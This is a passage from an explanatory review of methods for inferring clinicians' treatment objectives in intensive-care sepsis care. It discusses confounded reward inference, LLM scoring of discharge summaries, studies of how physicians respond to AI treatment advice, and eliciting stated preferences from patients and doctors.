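Suppose the analyst in the hundred-patient example pairs each of the 85 survivors with each of the 15 patients who died. In 684 pairs, the survivor went without the vasopressor and the other patient received it. In 84 pairs, it was the other way round. In the remaining 507, both patients had the same treatment, so those pairs contain no information about the drug. The Bradley–Terry model then assigns withholding the drug a reward ln(684/84) ≈ 2.1 higher than giving it, although the drug saved eight of the forty grey patients.

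Tan and colleagues' reward penalised higher doses for patients with low organ failure scores. The penalty may sensibly discourage overtreatment, but confounding of this kind would produce the same pattern.

An analyst could avoid the problem by adding signs from the notes, such as greyness, to the patient's state. These signs would have to come from notes written before the decision, such as a nurse's entry that morning. Tan and colleagues suggest that future work use notes from throughout the stay.

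The clinician who writes a discharge summary also knows how the stay ended. She may describe a risky early decision as well judged because the patient recovered. This makes the summary a poor guide to what she was weighing up at the time, though it matters less for someone who only wants to score outcomes. The language model was also instructed that going home generally reflects good recovery, so some of the correlation between its scores and discharge destination came from the instructions.

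Doctors choose what to put in a summary, and they may leave out a bed shortage or an argument with the family. The study also included only patients with a summary dated within 14 days of leaving intensive care. Tan and colleagues warn that this may favour well-documented cases.

The language model's judgement could be another source of error. To check it, three clinicians scored 150 summaries. The model gave exactly the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians gave the same score 74% of the time. This is good evidence that the model applied the scale about as consistently as a doctor. However, the clinicians used the same scale, so their agreement doesn't show that it reflects what doctors value. For example, the scale ranks a prolonged, expected death above an abrupt one, which might be a fair judgement of the care, but a patient might not prefer the longer death.

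Goals of care create a similar difficulty. The instructions strongly favour a 3 for a survivor who moves to a hospice or to comfort care, the same score given to someone who will need a ventilator permanently. The summary may record that the patient chose comfort care, but the scale doesn't measure whether doctors did what the patient wanted. A reward trained on these scores could therefore count respect for a patient's decision as a treatment failure.

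### Clinicians respond to a policy's advice

Researchers can also ask clinicians for their reasons while they are making a decision. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) had 24 intensive-care clinicians, 15 of them senior physicians, think aloud as they treated four sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV on screen. The treatment advice they saw came from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, and the researchers chose moments when it differed from what doctors had most often done.

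Each clinician decided the first case without advice. The second came with a plain recommendation, the third with a chart of the measurements behind it, and the fourth with a ranking of alternative treatments. The clinicians responded in four ways:

- Seven ignored the advice. They had usually settled on a plan already, and in three of their 21 decisions with advice they did not mention the recommendation at all.
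- Twelve negotiated with it. They might accept the fluid but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or put off part of the treatment.
- Three considered it as a whole and either accepted or rejected it, tending to accept when they were unsure.
- Two relied on it for at least part of every decision.

Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside. They might raise the patient's legs to test whether more fluid would help, or use ultrasound. Some also wanted to know about the patient's general appearance, and one asked, "How ill do they look?" In the example of the hundred patients, who gets the drug depends on how ill each patient looks.

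Clinicians who thought aloud also gave reasons that a recorded dose would not reveal. One rejected a vasopressor because she suspected that high blood sugar was making the patient lose fluid. Another didn't object to a vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluid failed. In data with four-hour windows, this plan would look like full agreement with the advice if the fluid failed and like partial disagreement if it worked.

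The cases were contentious by design, and all the clinicians worked in one hospital system. They also had roughly the same data as the AI, so the study shows which bedside facts they wanted but not how those facts would have changed their decisions.

### Decisions better than the advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that measured the quality of the decisions. The experiment used a different system, which finds 100 similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. Off-policy evaluation on 6,928 patients favoured the system over doctors overall. For patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, the estimate favoured the doctors but was too uncertain to show that they did better.

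The researchers wrote up six complex cases and recruited 228 American critical-care physicians, who each treated four to six of them. For every case but one, the physicians saw advice in one of three formats, chosen at random. A panel of five specialists, who did not see the advice, had already rated each possible treatment from 1 to 7 by how likely it was to help the patient. The researchers counted a decision as optimal if the physician chose the treatment with the highest rating for that case.

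| Advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better with a single recommendation than with options to avoid, but no format was significantly better or worse than no advice. Physicians given a single recommendation, which was often poor, did much better than they would have by always following it. When the recommendation was poor, they chose a neighbouring plan 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for physicians without advice, though this difference could be due to chance. These neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than plans further from the advice. Some physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

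The benchmark for an optimal decision is a set of specialists' stated opinions. The panel had to discuss 28 of the 88 treatments because individual ratings differed by more than three points. The specialists were asked what would "help the patient", which left each of them to decide what counts as help. In one case, a 51-year-old man with advanced pancreatic cancer had refused resuscitation and a breathing tube but wanted aggressive treatment otherwise, so that he could go home to his family. The researchers based such details on patients' discharge notes because the structured data did not include them.

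### Records made after the advice

Neither experiment followed what happened to hospital records afterwards, but their results suggest how advice would affect them. In the 2026 study, physicians chose the system's single recommended plan 8.0% of the time without advice and 26.8% of the time with it. Suppose a hospital stored these decisions but not the advice. An analyst who applied the Boltzmann model with α = 1, treating each decision as a choice between that plan and everything else, would calculate:

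- without advice: ln(0.08/0.92) = −2.4
- with advice: ln(0.268/0.732) = −1.0

The plan seems to have gained 1.4 units of value, which could happen if doctors came to care more about what it achieves, but could also happen without any change in their objectives. The advice may have changed what they believed about the treatment, or an unsure physician may have accepted it to save time.

Action matching would also become misleading. A model that always predicted the recommended plan would have matched 8.0% of the unaided decisions and 26.8% of the advised ones, without having learned anything about doctors. A system retrained on the later records would partly be learning from its own earlier advice.

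Removing the decisions in which doctors followed the advice would not fully solve this, because advice can change a decision without being followed. In the 2023 study, full agreement with the AI was 33% without advice and 42% with it, while agreement with the senior physicians' majority choice was 63% without advice and 50% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Of the 36 advised decisions that departed from the majority choice, only six fully matched the advice, though some clinicians would have departed from the majority anyway. Still, a hospital that flagged only accepted recommendations could miss much of the effect.

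One participant gave up a plan to start a vasopressor after seeing how few doctors had done so in similar past cases. If many doctors responded this way, an analyst might mistake the resulting uniformity for independent agreement.

Hospitals could reduce the problem by recording when each recommendation appeared on screen, along with its content, and by asking doctors for their plan before showing them the recommendation. They could also withhold advice at random in some cases, as the 2026 experiment did. Even those cases might not show unaided judgement, because a doctor who has used a system for months may have learned to choose what it would recommend. Records from before the hospital introduced the system would avoid this, but they would describe older practice.

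### Asking patients and doctors what they prefer

Researchers can ask people for their preferences instead of inferring them from decisions. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* cites a survey in which patients and healthcare providers ranked six features of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Patients ranked a low risk of liver damage first, followed by how the drug is taken and how often. Providers ranked how the drug is taken and how often lowest. Prescriptions alone would not reveal this disagreement, because providers write them.

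The paper simulates a way to combine the two views. Each of its 10,000 invented scenarios has one text-based description from the community's perspective and one from a physician's. The same small network uses each description to predict an outcome, such as whether a patient will take a medicine. A weight from 0 (physician only) to 1 (community only) then combines the two predictions. The algorithm adjusts this weight to increase agreement with simulated feedback from both groups. The community feedback is plentiful but contains random errors, while the physician feedback is scarce and leans towards predicting that patients will take their medicine.

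The learned weight generally moved in a sensible direction, towards physicians when community feedback was noisier and towards the community when physicians were more biased. But it tended to approach 0 or 1 when only one source was unreliable, whereas predictions were most accurate with weights of about 0.4 to 0.6. The learned weight also rose to nearly 1 in one set of runs where neither source was noisy or biased. A high weight therefore doesn't mean that the community's view was more accurate.

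The mixing weight makes a hidden choice visible, because a designer has to decide how much each group's view counts. But it does not show what either group wants, and no real patients or physicians took part.

### Stated and inferred objectives

The best argument for asking people is that they can report things no record holds. The clinician with the hundred patients could explain that she gave the drug to the grey ones. She could also say how much she thought the drug would help them and, separately, how much survival mattered to her compared with the drug's burden, beliefs and values that are mixed together in her decisions. Researchers can also ask about limits, such as whether she would ever exceed a certain dose, and about situations that rarely arise. Patients can state their own goals, as the man with pancreatic cancer did, whereas a treatment record combines the patient's wishes with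 the doctor's.

People leave out goals they take for granted. A doctor asked what she wants for a patient on a ventilator may say that he should breathe on his own soon and avoid pneumonia. She may not add that he should be free of pain, because every colleague already knows that. A policy built from her answer might cut his pain relief to get him off the ventilator sooner. Her recorded decisions would contain evidence of the missing goal, because she gave pain relief even when it delayed weaning.

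In the 2026 experiment, 158 physicians wrote comments, and only three said they wanted the system to consider goals other than survival. The researchers had asked about the AI, not for a list of goals, so the other 155 physicians' silence on other goals is very weak evidence of what they value. But an objective built from these comments would be almost entirely about survival.

Clinicians also rarely state how much of one goal they would give up for another. Two doctors can both say that they want survival with few side effects, then choose very different doses. Inferring weights from their decisions is an attempt to measure this trade-off, though confounding can make the weights badly wrong.

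Clinicians' stated opinions can also differ from their behavior. In the 2023 study, clinicians rated the AI's advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with a chart of the measurements behind it, but they followed it about as often without the chart. For the same reason, the intensivist's approval of Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's reward is weak evidence of how doctors behave.

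Tan and colleagues favour treating a reward function as an imperfect observation of an underlying objective. A doctor's stated goals can also be treated as evidence, which her decisions may support or contradict. Researchers could ask her to list her goals, then give her written cases in which those goals conflict, to learn how much of one she would give up for another. They could then look for real decisions that the list does not explain and ask her about each one soon afterwards. She might mention pain relief, or remember that the patient looked grey. She might also invent a plausible reason, so the researchers would need to check whether the revised list predicts her next decisions better than the original did.
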